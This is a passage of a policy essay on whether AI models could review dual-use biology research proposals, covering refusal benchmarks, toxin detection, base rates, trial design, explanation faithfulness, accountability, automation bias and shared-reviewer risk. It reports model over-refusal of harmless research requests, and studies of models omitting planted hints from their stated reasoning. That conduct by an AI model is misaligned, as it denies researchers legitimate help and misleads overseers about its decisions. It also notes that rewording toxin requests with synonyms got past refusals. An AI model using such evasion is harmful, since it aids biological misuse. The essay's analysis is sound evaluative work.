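| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused more requests than any other model but barely distinguished dangerous ones from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the best score, though it ranked only seventh in strictness. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as its predecessor, which had already refused every dangerous one.

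Recognising obvious danger also seems to be a different skill from making finer distinctions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of a separate group of openly harmful requests, but only 17% of the dangerous-target requests in the table. Helping with the dangerous-target requests may sometimes have been right, because they came with a legitimate research purpose and designing something that binds to a toxin can be a step towards an antidote.

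The main weakness of RefusalBench as evidence about proposals is that its labels come from fixed rules, such as whether the organism is on the US government's list of dangerous agents or whether a database tags the protein as a toxin. A model that had memorised the lists could get a perfect score. But the 2026 policy no longer relies on a list of agents, and the cattle bacterium may not be on any list. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that it would take independent experts to tell justified refusals from excessive ones in the middle category.

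### When the danger is in the sequence

Some proposals will include the full sequence of a protein or gene, and the hazard may lie in the sequence itself. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise this kind of hazard. The study used 631 answers that Gemini 3 Flash had given to requests for toxin-like proteins. Specialist software rated 320 of the answers as plausible toxins. Five other models then judged whether each answer was a genuine biosecurity threat.

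GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 caught none of the 320 supposed toxins, GLM-3-Turbo caught one and GPT-4o caught four. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with 56 (17.5%), but it also flagged 49 (15.8%) of the 311 answers that the software had passed. That is hardly better than picking at random. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 the narrower question of whether each protein was toxic, safety filtering blocked 99% of the queries.

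The failure is a little less serious than it sounds. The software's ratings are predictions that nobody has checked in a laboratory, and a model could reasonably rate a short protein resembling spider venom as no great threat to the public. People can't recognise a toxin from a string of letters either. Quan and colleagues conclude that the job needs specialist software, so a sensible agency would have both its AI reviewer and its human committees use it.

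Their work also contains some of the clearest evidence that refusals can depend on wording. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original requests for toxins, but when the researchers replaced words with synonyms in a sample of 50 requests, 52% produced a protein that the software flagged. A small classifier that the team trained only for this task did better. It stopped 98.9% of the original requests and 1% of harmless ones, and it still caught 92% when the researchers disguised the requests as legitimate research. The 92% is probably the more relevant figure because an applicant's proposal always looks like legitimate research, but it applies only to one narrow kind of hazard.

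### Why nobody has the answer key

All these tests use answers that somebody wrote or calculated, because disasters are too rare for reviewers to be judged by which approved experiments cause one. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, before allowing for more capable AI, which is one such epidemic every 333 years on average. Even a reviewer that halved the risk, which is surely too much to expect, would prevent only one every 667 years, and nobody could tell from the record that it had worked.

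If a reviewer blocks the microbiologist's last experiment, nobody will learn whether her altered bacterium would have infected human cells. The record therefore contains results only for work that reviewers thought safe enough to allow. If a reviewer blocked every project, nobody could show that it was wrong about any particular one.

That leaves expert opinion, which is also the standard in the American rules. When experts disagree, grading an AI reviewer against them can rank a less accurate reviewer above a more accurate one. Suppose a typical expert classifies 80% of proposals correctly. A perfect AI reviewer would agree with that expert only 80% of the time, and an evaluator would record the other 20% as the AI's mistakes. A model that had learned to copy the expert's errors could agree 95% of the time and score higher. Two such experts would agree on only 68% of proposals if their errors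 were unrelated.

Past decisions are also a poor standard for comparing AI reviewers with human ones, because the human reviewers may have influenced those decisions. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared AI reviews with 77 human reviews of 40 papers submitted to a cardiology journal, half of which the journal had accepted. It measured both by their agreement with the editor's final decision. The editor had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, so the human reviewers had helped set the standard they were measured against. The same problem would arise if someone graded an AI reviewer against an IRE's past decisions and then compared its score with that of the IRE's own members.

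A cheap alternative is to let several AI models vote on the right answer, but models can agree for reasons other than being correct. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* suggests that similar training data may explain part of the agreement it found between models.

### Eighteen hits and 499 false alarms

Suppose someone solved the measurement problem and found an AI reviewer that catches 90% of dangerous proposals and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Such a reviewer would be far better than anything in the BioSecBench-Refusal results. Suppose also that a country's researchers submit 10,000 proposals a year, of which 20 are dangerous (both numbers are invented).

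The reviewer catches 18 of the 20 dangerous proposals. It also flags 5% of the other 9,980, which adds 499 false alarms. Only 3.5% of the 517 flagged proposals are dangerous, because real hazards are so rare. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.2%.

If the AI reviewer only screens proposals, people read the 517 it flags instead of all 10,000. At ten hours each, that would take about three people a year. If these people are also right about 90% of the dangerous proposals and 95% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's, they will stop about 16 dangerous projects and 25 harmless ones. Adding human review lets more dangerous projects through, because either the AI or the people can miss one, but it clears nearly all the harmless projects that the AI flagged by mistake.

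If the AI reviewer decides, all 499 harmless projects stop unless their applicants appeal, or about 28 for each dangerous one. That is hard to justify while human reviewers are available, because a second look by people corrects most of the AI's mistakes with modest drawbacks. If each of the 18 dangerous projects really might have started a pandemic, 28 delayed studies for each would be a small loss, and an AI decision would beat a human committee that caught only half of the hazards. But most dangerous proposals threaten something much smaller than a pandemic, and some of the 499 would be vaccine or tuberculosis research that saves lives.

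The tested models would widen the gap. At the rates in the RefusalBench table, Grok 4.20 would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 300 proposals. Claude Opus 4.7 would catch all 20 but wrongly flag more than 7,600, which is little better than having people read everything. These figures are only illustrations, because RefusalBench requests aren't proposals. If applicants hid their hazards as well as BioSecBench-Refusal does, a reviewer with GPT-5.5's detection rate would find three or four of the 20.

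Screening twice can reduce the number of papers people have to read. Sharma and colleagues ran a keyword search that removed more than 95% of the papers before their model read any. If the model had scored all the remaining papers and flagged them at the same rate, people would have had about 550 to check, or 1% of the original number. But a paper with no suspicious keywords never reaches the model, and a concealed hazard is likely to be in such a paper.

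### How to compare people and AI fairly

A fair test would give human panels and an AI reviewer the same proposals, including some in which the testers had planted a hazard. This would be expensive but technically feasible.

The testers would start with several hundred real, harmless proposals, with names and institutions removed. Experts would then write a second version of some of them, adding a step that could produce one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. They would describe the step in no more detail than a proposal normally contains, and keep the files secure. They should state some hazards openly, describe others in bland language, and make others visible only in attached data. No reviewer would see both versions of a proposal. All the material would have to be new and unpublished, so that it could not be in the model's training data.

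The number of planted cases needed depends on how large a difference between reviewers matters. Testers would need roughly 80 cases to have a good chance of distinguishing a reviewer that catches 60% of hazards from one that catches 80%, and nearly 300 to distinguish 70% from 80%.

Each human panel should have five members with the expertise an IRE needs, and they should record individual ratings before they talk. The AI reviewer should be a fixed version, with the supplier's filter switched off if possible. If the filter stays on, a blocked proposal should count as a failure, because it leaves the committee without a verdict. A third group of panels would see the AI's advice after giving their own ratings, since the practical choice may be between human review with and without AI advice.

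Reviewers shouldn't know which proposals contain a planted hazard, or how many do. The people marking the answers shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote them. Models tend to write longer answers, which could reveal the source, so everyone should use the same short form to state which step is dangerous, which outcome it could lead to and how likely that outcome is. A reviewer who flagged the right proposal for the wrong reason would get partial credit at most.

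Evaluators have to settle the scoring before anyone sees the results, or each side will choose the measure that suits it. In a hypothetical test with 80 planted hazards and 320 harmless proposals, the human panels catch 56 hazards and wrongly flag 16 harmless proposals, while the AI reviewer catches 64 and wrongly flags 48. The AI finds eight more hazards but raises 32 more false alarms, or four for each extra hazard, which seems worthwhile.

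But one proposal in five is dangerous in that test, compared with one in 500 in the earlier example. If 20 of 10,000 proposals were dangerous, the AI reviewer would, at the same detection rates, catch two more hazards and raise 998 more false alarms, or 499 for each extra hazard. The testers would have to recalculate their results for a realistic share of dangerous proposals before deciding which reviewer is better, and a public body would have to say beforehand how many extra false alarms it would accept to catch one more hazard.

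Human reviewers may also behave differently when hazards are common. Someone who finds a problem in every fifth proposal will probably read the next one more carefully than someone who has seen 400 harmless ones in a row. An AI reviewer wouldn't tire in the same way, so a test with many hazards may overstate how well people perform compared with AI in ordinary review. To check for this, a few universities could agree to let testers occasionally add a planted proposal to their committees' ordinary work and withdraw it before anyone acted on the decision.

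Planted cases test whether a reviewer can find hazards that the testers thought of. To cover hazards that nobody thought of, the testers could add the prediction test suggested earlier, in which both the human panels and the AI predict the results of experiments. To test how well reviewers apply the legal standard, they could ask 20 or more independent experts whether they would expect a harmful outcome, and report the split. If the experts divide 11 to 9, a reviewer who rates the case as borderline has done well, which a simple right-or-wrong mark would not show.

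The results would hold only for the model and fields tested. *LLM tool use in manuscript review* asks who should check a model's competence in a particular field, and how often, and notes that a narrow specialty may have little published research. A model that did well on influenza could do badly on an obscure cattle bacterium, so the planted proposals should cover both neglected and well-known organisms. Three of the four models that Marshall and colleagues re-ran had changed within weeks, so the testers should also keep back some planted proposals that no supplier has seen, to use each time the model or its filter changes.

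## Whether an AI decision can be explained, contested and owned by someone

An accurate reviewer can still leave the people affected with no way to learn why it made a decision, or to object. This is a common and fair complaint about AI systems, but for most of the past fifty years outsiders could also find out very little about how human review committees in the United States reached their decisions.

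### How open human review has been

In January 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, faxed nearly 400 universities, companies and laboratories. He asked for the minutes of their last two biosafety committee meetings, which anyone is entitled to see under NIH's guidelines. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny* (Field, 2005), an article in the Chronicle of Higher Education, reports that about four in five universities eventually replied, but only 45% of biotechnology companies did. Two-thirds of the public universities and 57% of the private ones produced minutes that showed a committee reviewing research.

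Some committees had no minutes to send. Tulane University was developing vaccines against anthrax and plague, but its committee had worked by telephone and email until that year. The Medical College of Wisconsin said its committee had reviewed 222 projects in three and a half years, but could document this only with approval letters. The biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii sent minutes of two meetings and later acknowledged writing them from memory for the Sunshine Project. NIH officials thought that many universities had simply misunderstood the guidelines. In May 2004 the agency sent committees a memo, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004).

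The Sunshine Project, a campaign group applying its own standard, rated public oversight as adequate at fewer than 5% of 439 committees, according to UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. Hammond (2007), in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond*, gave Congress a finding that is easier to check. He compared the minutes of 100 institutions with high-containment laboratories against public databases of federal grants. Only two institutions' minutes showed that the committee had reviewed every grant that seemed to need such a laboratory. He reported this as 2%, but 32 of the institutions had no such grants, so 2 in 68, or 3%, is fairer. Gaps in the minutes don't prove that nobody reviewed the work, because most of the minutes didn't routinely name the organisms involved.

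Little had changed by late 2021, when a reporter asked eight institutions around New York City for their minutes. None had supplied any after six weeks, according to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022). Four eventually did, and a fifth had them ready after nearly five months. The three meetings the reporter managed to observe were brisk and serious. At Columbia University, a community member questioned whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS had good enough procedures to keep the two viruses apart. So a secretive committee may be doing its job well, but outsiders can't tell. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit committees to check.

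The rule requiring institutions to post their minutes from June 2025 also led NIH to publish the names and roles of every registered committee's members. The minutes vary in detail. The minutes from Nova Southeastern University (2025) include specific questions about one project, such as how much virus the laboratory would produce. They also record a 6–0 vote for a project on fluoride and tooth development with the discussion field left blank, perhaps because there was nothing to discuss. The committee at SDBRI (2025), a research institute in San Diego, responded to the rule by deciding to record a summary, a risk assessment and the members' discussion for each project.

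National review has been more secretive than local review. HHS did not publish the names of its P3CO reviewers, so nobody outside could check their expertise or conflicts of interest. The ITPRB will have to name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts. The U.S. government policy requires it to report its recommendations every year, but not to publish the reasons for them.

An AI reviewer could easily improve on this record in one respect, by writing out reasons for every decision. It is harder to determine whether those reasons should be believed.

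### What an AI reviewer's reasons are worth

Suppose an AI reviewer rejects the cattle proposal and gives as its reason that the altered strain might infect people. That reason may differ from the cause of the rejection, which is whatever in the proposal changed the output. The cause might be the passage about the strain or the name of a little-known university.

The reasons people give for a decision can also differ from what caused it. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A committee member who says she was worried about containment may be equally wrong about what swayed her.

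Researchers can test an AI model's explanation of its answer by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

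Chen and colleagues had tried this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The models Young tested did better, acknowledging the hint in about 70% of 10,276 switched answers, though the rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. They acknowledged it least often, 36% of the time, when the hint was that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. This could matter for dual-use review, since an agency may well tell its AI reviewer how it rated an earlier version of the same proposal.

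These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of hints in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. Marking the same answers a second way raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%.

Many models write out their working before they answer, and users may see only the answer. A keyword search found that models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two models that Sharma and colleagues used to score biology papers, the figures were 93% and zero. An agency would therefore have to keep the working and show it to anyone who contests a decision.

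Even a model's written reasoning can mislead. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that models sometimes correct a mistake internally without changing the written steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that they can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But it cites evidence that written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer right, which may often be true of a long and complicated proposal. However, visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how the strongest models reach their answers.

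Instructing a model to disclose what influenced its answer doesn't make its explanation reliable. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025. They mentioned a planted hint 20.7% of the time, and 21.8% when told that their reasoning was being monitored. When instructed to report any hints, they always did, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points.

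When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, 99.4% of the replies were yes. He takes this as a sign that they had chosen not to report it, which seems too strong. The question was leading, and models that report hints that aren't there might agree to almost anything. The 20.7% also includes cases where the model ignored the hint and so had little reason to mention it. And the study identified reports of hints by searching for words such as "hint", so some of the false reports may have been statements that there was no hint.

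An AI reviewer's stated reasons protect much better against false alarms than against missed hazards. If it refuses the cattle proposal and quotes a sentence as grounds for concern, the microbiologist can show that sentence to a specialist, who can judge whether the concern is sound. It then matters little what caused the model to raise it. An approval contains no such sentence. If the AI reviewer passed a dangerous plan because the applicant mentioned that a famous university had approved similar work, the written reasons might well leave that out, and nobody would have a claim to check.

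### Changing one fact and running the case again

Young's method of asking twice, with one thing changed, would also work on real decisions. Suppose an agency runs the cattle proposal 20 times and the AI reviewer flags it in 18 runs (these numbers are invented). Staff then replace the ordinary laboratory strain with a weakened one, and the reviewer flags the proposal in 3 of 20 runs. When they restore the original strain and swap the university for a more famous one, it flags 17 of 20. From this test, which no committee could offer her, the microbiologist learns that her choice of strain caused the flags and what she could change to get a different verdict.

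She would know less about the effect of her university's name. A drop from 18 to 17 could easily be chance, and so could a somewhat larger one. The agency would need about 200 runs of each version to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%, which is manageable for software but would be a lot of reading for people.

Staff could use the same method to check approvals, by adding a plainly dangerous step to a proposal the AI reviewer had passed and resubmitting it. If the altered proposal still passed, the original approval would be very weak evidence that the research was safe.

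Changing one fact at a time can miss what drove a verdict. If a proposal has two dangerous steps, removing either one may leave the flag in place, so neither seems to matter. Staff also have to think of the right fact to change, and they might test the university's name without suspecting that the AI reviewer favours long proposals. Even if they find what drove a verdict, the verdict may be wrong, because an AI reviewer could respond to exactly the facts it should and still badly misjudge how dangerous they are.

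### Who answers for a wrong decision

Under the 2026 policy, researchers and their universities can both be held responsible for false information. The researcher signs a statement, and a university official certifies each application "under penalty of law". The U.S. government also wants every life-science award to state that compliance with the policy is material to its decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for money. The agency may also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by her university.

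These penalties all fall on researchers and their employers. The policy sets none for an ITPRB member who recommends a dangerous project or an agency official who funds it. If the microbiologist describes her plan honestly, everyone approves it and people fall ill, nobody is responsible under the policy for the misjudgement. Neighbours could sue the university for negligence, but American law generally protects the government from claims over decisions that involved an official's judgement. Courts have not tested whether this protection would cover a decision that no official made.

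Reviewers in the present system barely answer for their mistakes, so an AI reviewer would take away little accountability. It could still make things worse by giving everyone somebody else to blame. The agency could blame the supplier, and the supplier could point to its contract and the agency's instructions. The judge in the humanities case refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. A clear rule would do the same for research review by naming an official who answers for the AI reviewer's decisions as if they were her own.

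Universities that use AI to check their own applications would face a different problem. If the tool flags the microbiologist's last experiment and the official certifies the application anyway, the flag could later become evidence that the university knew of the danger. That gives the official a reason to treat every flag as correct, or not to run the tool. Doctors face a similar problem, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis. They may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, but also for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. One sensible suggestion from that debate is that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected the advice, and "the system recommended it" should not count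 as a reason.

### How an applicant could appeal

The 2026 policy sets out no appeal process. An applicant whose project the ITPRB rejects could redesign the experiment and apply again, or ask the agency to reconsider, since the ITPRB only makes a recommendation. She could also sue, but courts usually give agencies wide discretion over which applications to fund. Agencies must still issue guidance to research institutions, and that guidance might add a formal way to appeal.

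To appeal an AI reviewer's decision effectively, an applicant would need the passages it relied on, its written working, and the right to request a few reruns with facts of her choosing. The person hearing the appeal would need the authority to overturn the decision and enough time to read the whole proposal. Giving the applicant this information would carry little security risk because she wrote the plan. Publishing it would be much riskier, since a precise account of which step makes a microbe more dangerous is useful to someone who wants to do harm. People living near the lab would therefore learn less than the applicant, as they do now when a committee blacks out parts of its minutes.

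### Whether people stay in charge

Most proposals for AI in research review would leave the final decision to a person. Hosseini and colleagues favour this because they think people should make the value judgements. But the person who makes the final decision may not exercise independent judgement, and medical researchers have done a good deal of work on what happens when the advice is wrong.

In one experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of wrong suggestions, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than a real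 product would have, and no patients were at stake.

Training may not prevent this. Forty-four doctors with 20 hours each of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's suggestions contained deliberate errors. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A biosafety committee that defers to its most senior virologist already has the same problem.

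People can also make the opposite mistake. In a randomised trial, 50 doctors worked on difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the wrong questions, much as the novices in the biology tests seem to have done.

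The most worrying result for dual-use review is that people can miss more problems when the software raises no alarm. Ten breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. They caught 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they worked unaided, but only 39% when they had the AI's prompts and it had marked nothing. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors. Still, a committee member could easily read a proposal less carefully after seeing that the AI reviewer found no problem.

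We can use those two figures to estimate when AI advice would do more harm than good. Suppose a committee catches 71% of dangerous proposals by itself, but only 39% of those its AI reviewer has passed, and that it accepts every correct flag. If the AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 dangerous proposals, the committee finds about 8 of the other 20, for a total of 88. That is fewer than the 94 they would catch if the committee stayed as alert as it is without AI, but many more than 71. If the AI reviewer catches only 20, roughly what GPT-5.5 managed on the concealed hazards at its best, the total is 51, and the committee would have done better without it. To break even, the AI reviewer would have to catch about 52%.

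The exact figure means little for biosafety committees because it comes from radiologists. But the result suggests that a weak AI reviewer makes decisions worse if people trust it, even when they keep the final say. Having the committee record its ratings before seeing the AI's, as in the blind second reading described earlier, would avoid much of this danger.

### Two trials in which AI advice helped

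The largest trial of AI advice to scientific reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews of submitted papers. An hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reply with private suggestions. It pointed out vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It didn't propose new criticisms, and reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

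Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure may overstate the improvement, because the revised reviews were about 80 words longer on average and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly. The sample also included only reviewers who had taken up most of the suggestions.

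The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, which is not a statistically significant difference. This may reassure supporters of human control, because the AI system improved how reviewers explained themselves without detectably changing what they decided. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received feedback left their reviews unchanged, so they clearly weren't deferring to it. But advice about wording is easier to ignore than a verdict that a proposal is safe. Thakkar and colleagues also didn't test whether the conference accepted better papers. A biosafety committee could use a similar tool to prompt a member who had left the discussion field blank to say which step she had considered and why it seemed safe. It would cost about 50 cents and take about one minute per review.

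The other trial gave the AI system much more influence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

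Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Doctors worry that extra detections may include harmless growths while dangerous ones are still missed, so the trial also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that AI screening was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

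This is very good evidence that software can take over part of a safety-critical job while people keep the final decision. Wrong advice badly misled the radiologists in the laboratory experiment, but in real screening, where the software was presumably wrong much less often, patients did better when it was used.

### Why success in screening may not carry over

When a radiologist recalls a woman for tests, a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether she has cancer. If the radiologist misses a cancer, it often shows up within two years. The Swedish trial, which found around 600 cancers at screening, could therefore count both false alarms and missed cancers. If an IRE passes the cattle proposal, it will probably never learn whether that was a mistake, so an agency could copy the Swedish arrangement exactly without knowing whether it was working.

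Bad advice can go unnoticed, even when the outcomes are known, if nobody compares the two. Hundreds of American hospitals used software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had tested it. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the software missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alarms were false, according to Sánchez. Doctors hadn't noticed because they saw one patient at a time. An IRE that reviews a handful of risky proposals a year would be even less likely to notice a bad AI reviewer.

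The tasks also differ. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that AI advice may help most when people can check it that easily, and less when it is a fluent conclusion that takes as much work to verify as to reach, though no study has tested this directly. Dual-use review involves both kinds of advice. The microbiologist's IRE could quickly confirm that a quoted sentence describes altering the strain, but it would have to redo the analysis to check a claim that the alteration has a 3% chance of letting the bacterium infect people. Applicants can also reword a proposal to get past the software, a problem that doesn't arise with mammograms.

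Some evidence also suggests that people's skills decline once they rely on AI. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this is only an early warning. But a committee that loses the habit of looking for hazards won't be able to overrule an AI reviewer that misses one.

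An agency can't tell from real outcomes whether committee members are still thinking for themselves, so it would have to test them. It could attach deliberately wrong AI advice to some of the planted proposals suggested earlier. Counting how often members overrule the AI in ordinary work is easier but much less informative, because a committee that never does so may have an excellent AI reviewer or may have stopped reading the proposals.

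## What happens when everyone relies on the same reviewer

When one university's committee overlooks a hazard, one dangerous experiment goes ahead. If every university relied on the same AI reviewer, any kind of hazard it couldn't recognise would get past all of them. Such shared errors can also happen when universities use different reviewers that assess proposals in similar ways.

The AI conference AAAI-26 used the same AI reviewer to add one review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). King and Worthington also compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. But even a reviewer that is better on each paper can be a poor choice as the only reviewer for everyone.

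### A better tool can make joint decisions worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved something similar about hiring. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the top remaining candidate on its list. Under fairly mild conditions, each firm can do better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would hire better people on average if each made its own list. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's next choice instead of benefiting from a fresh look at the candidates.

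The proof doesn't carry over directly to dual-use review, because universities don't compete for a limited number of approvals. Even in hiring, the damage may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when employers share an algorithm, and finds no grave risk overall. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also conclude that sharing an algorithm is less of a problem than critics supposed, although Raghavan co-wrote the original proof. They point out that human employers share errors too, such as overrating attractive candidates.

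One of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments is much weaker for research review, though. Critics worry that if firms share an algorithm, it will shut some people out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one however firms choose. They accept that this wouldn't hold if firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed cutoff, and biosafety review is closer to using a cutoff. If a shared reviewer wrongly flags a harmless line of research, that research could stop at every university without any other project being approved in its place.

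### How often AI models make the same mistakes

A country could let each university choose its own model, but this would help only if different models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

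A panel of models may therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the panel is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Adding more models hardly helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of material and found that 32 models were worth only about two votes on a similar measure.

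Models can also fail together more often than pairwise comparisons suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested got the same 5.2% of maths problems wrong, about twice the share predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, so it is rough.

Panels can still be useful despite these results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 AI judges outperformed every individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

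People seem to share fewer errors than AI models do. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, while studies of human forecasters typically find 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This probably overstates the independence of real reviewers, because Kohli drew the ten answers at random from a large crowd, while five scientists on one university's IRE may have trained together and read the same journals.

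None of these studies used research proposals. Kohli also counted as "right" whatever answer most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings. In the closest biological evidence, Quan and colleagues tested five models on protein sequences, and four of them missed nearly every supposed toxin. A university would have gained almost nothing by choosing one of those four over another.

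### One hundred similar proposals

Shared errors can make review safer by lowering the chance that any dangerous proposal gets through. Suppose 100 institutions each receive a similar dangerous proposal, and each review has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the reviewers' errors are independent, about 10 proposals get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^100, or about 99.997%. If the reviewers all make the same errors, that chance falls to 10%, although all 100 proposals would then get through together.

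If all 100 institutions instead use one AI reviewer that gives the same verdict everywhere, there is a 10% chance that it passes all 100 proposals and a 90% chance that it stops them all. The average number passed is still 10. But if a single release is enough for a disaster, sharing a reviewer cuts the risk from near certainty to 10%.

However, few dangerous experiments would be certain to cause a disaster, and the advantage shrinks as the chance of each one causing a disaster falls. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster among the 100 institutions.

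| Chance that an approved project causes a disaster | With 100 independent reviewers | With one shared reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.997% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 10% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.00% | 0.95% |

If each project has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, it makes almost no difference whether institutions share a reviewer. Most dangerous laboratory work is probably at least that unlikely to cause one. Sharing a reviewer helps much more when the hazard is information, because once one laboratory publishes a dangerous method, another 99 publishing it adds little harm.

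Leaving each university's committee to decide alone creates a version of the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem. If several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on an honest judgment of the common good, the action will be taken more often than is best, because the person who most underestimates the harm decides for everybody. The paper proposes a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. A shared reviewer would have a similar effect on universities, since no single lenient committee could allow a dangerous method to be released.

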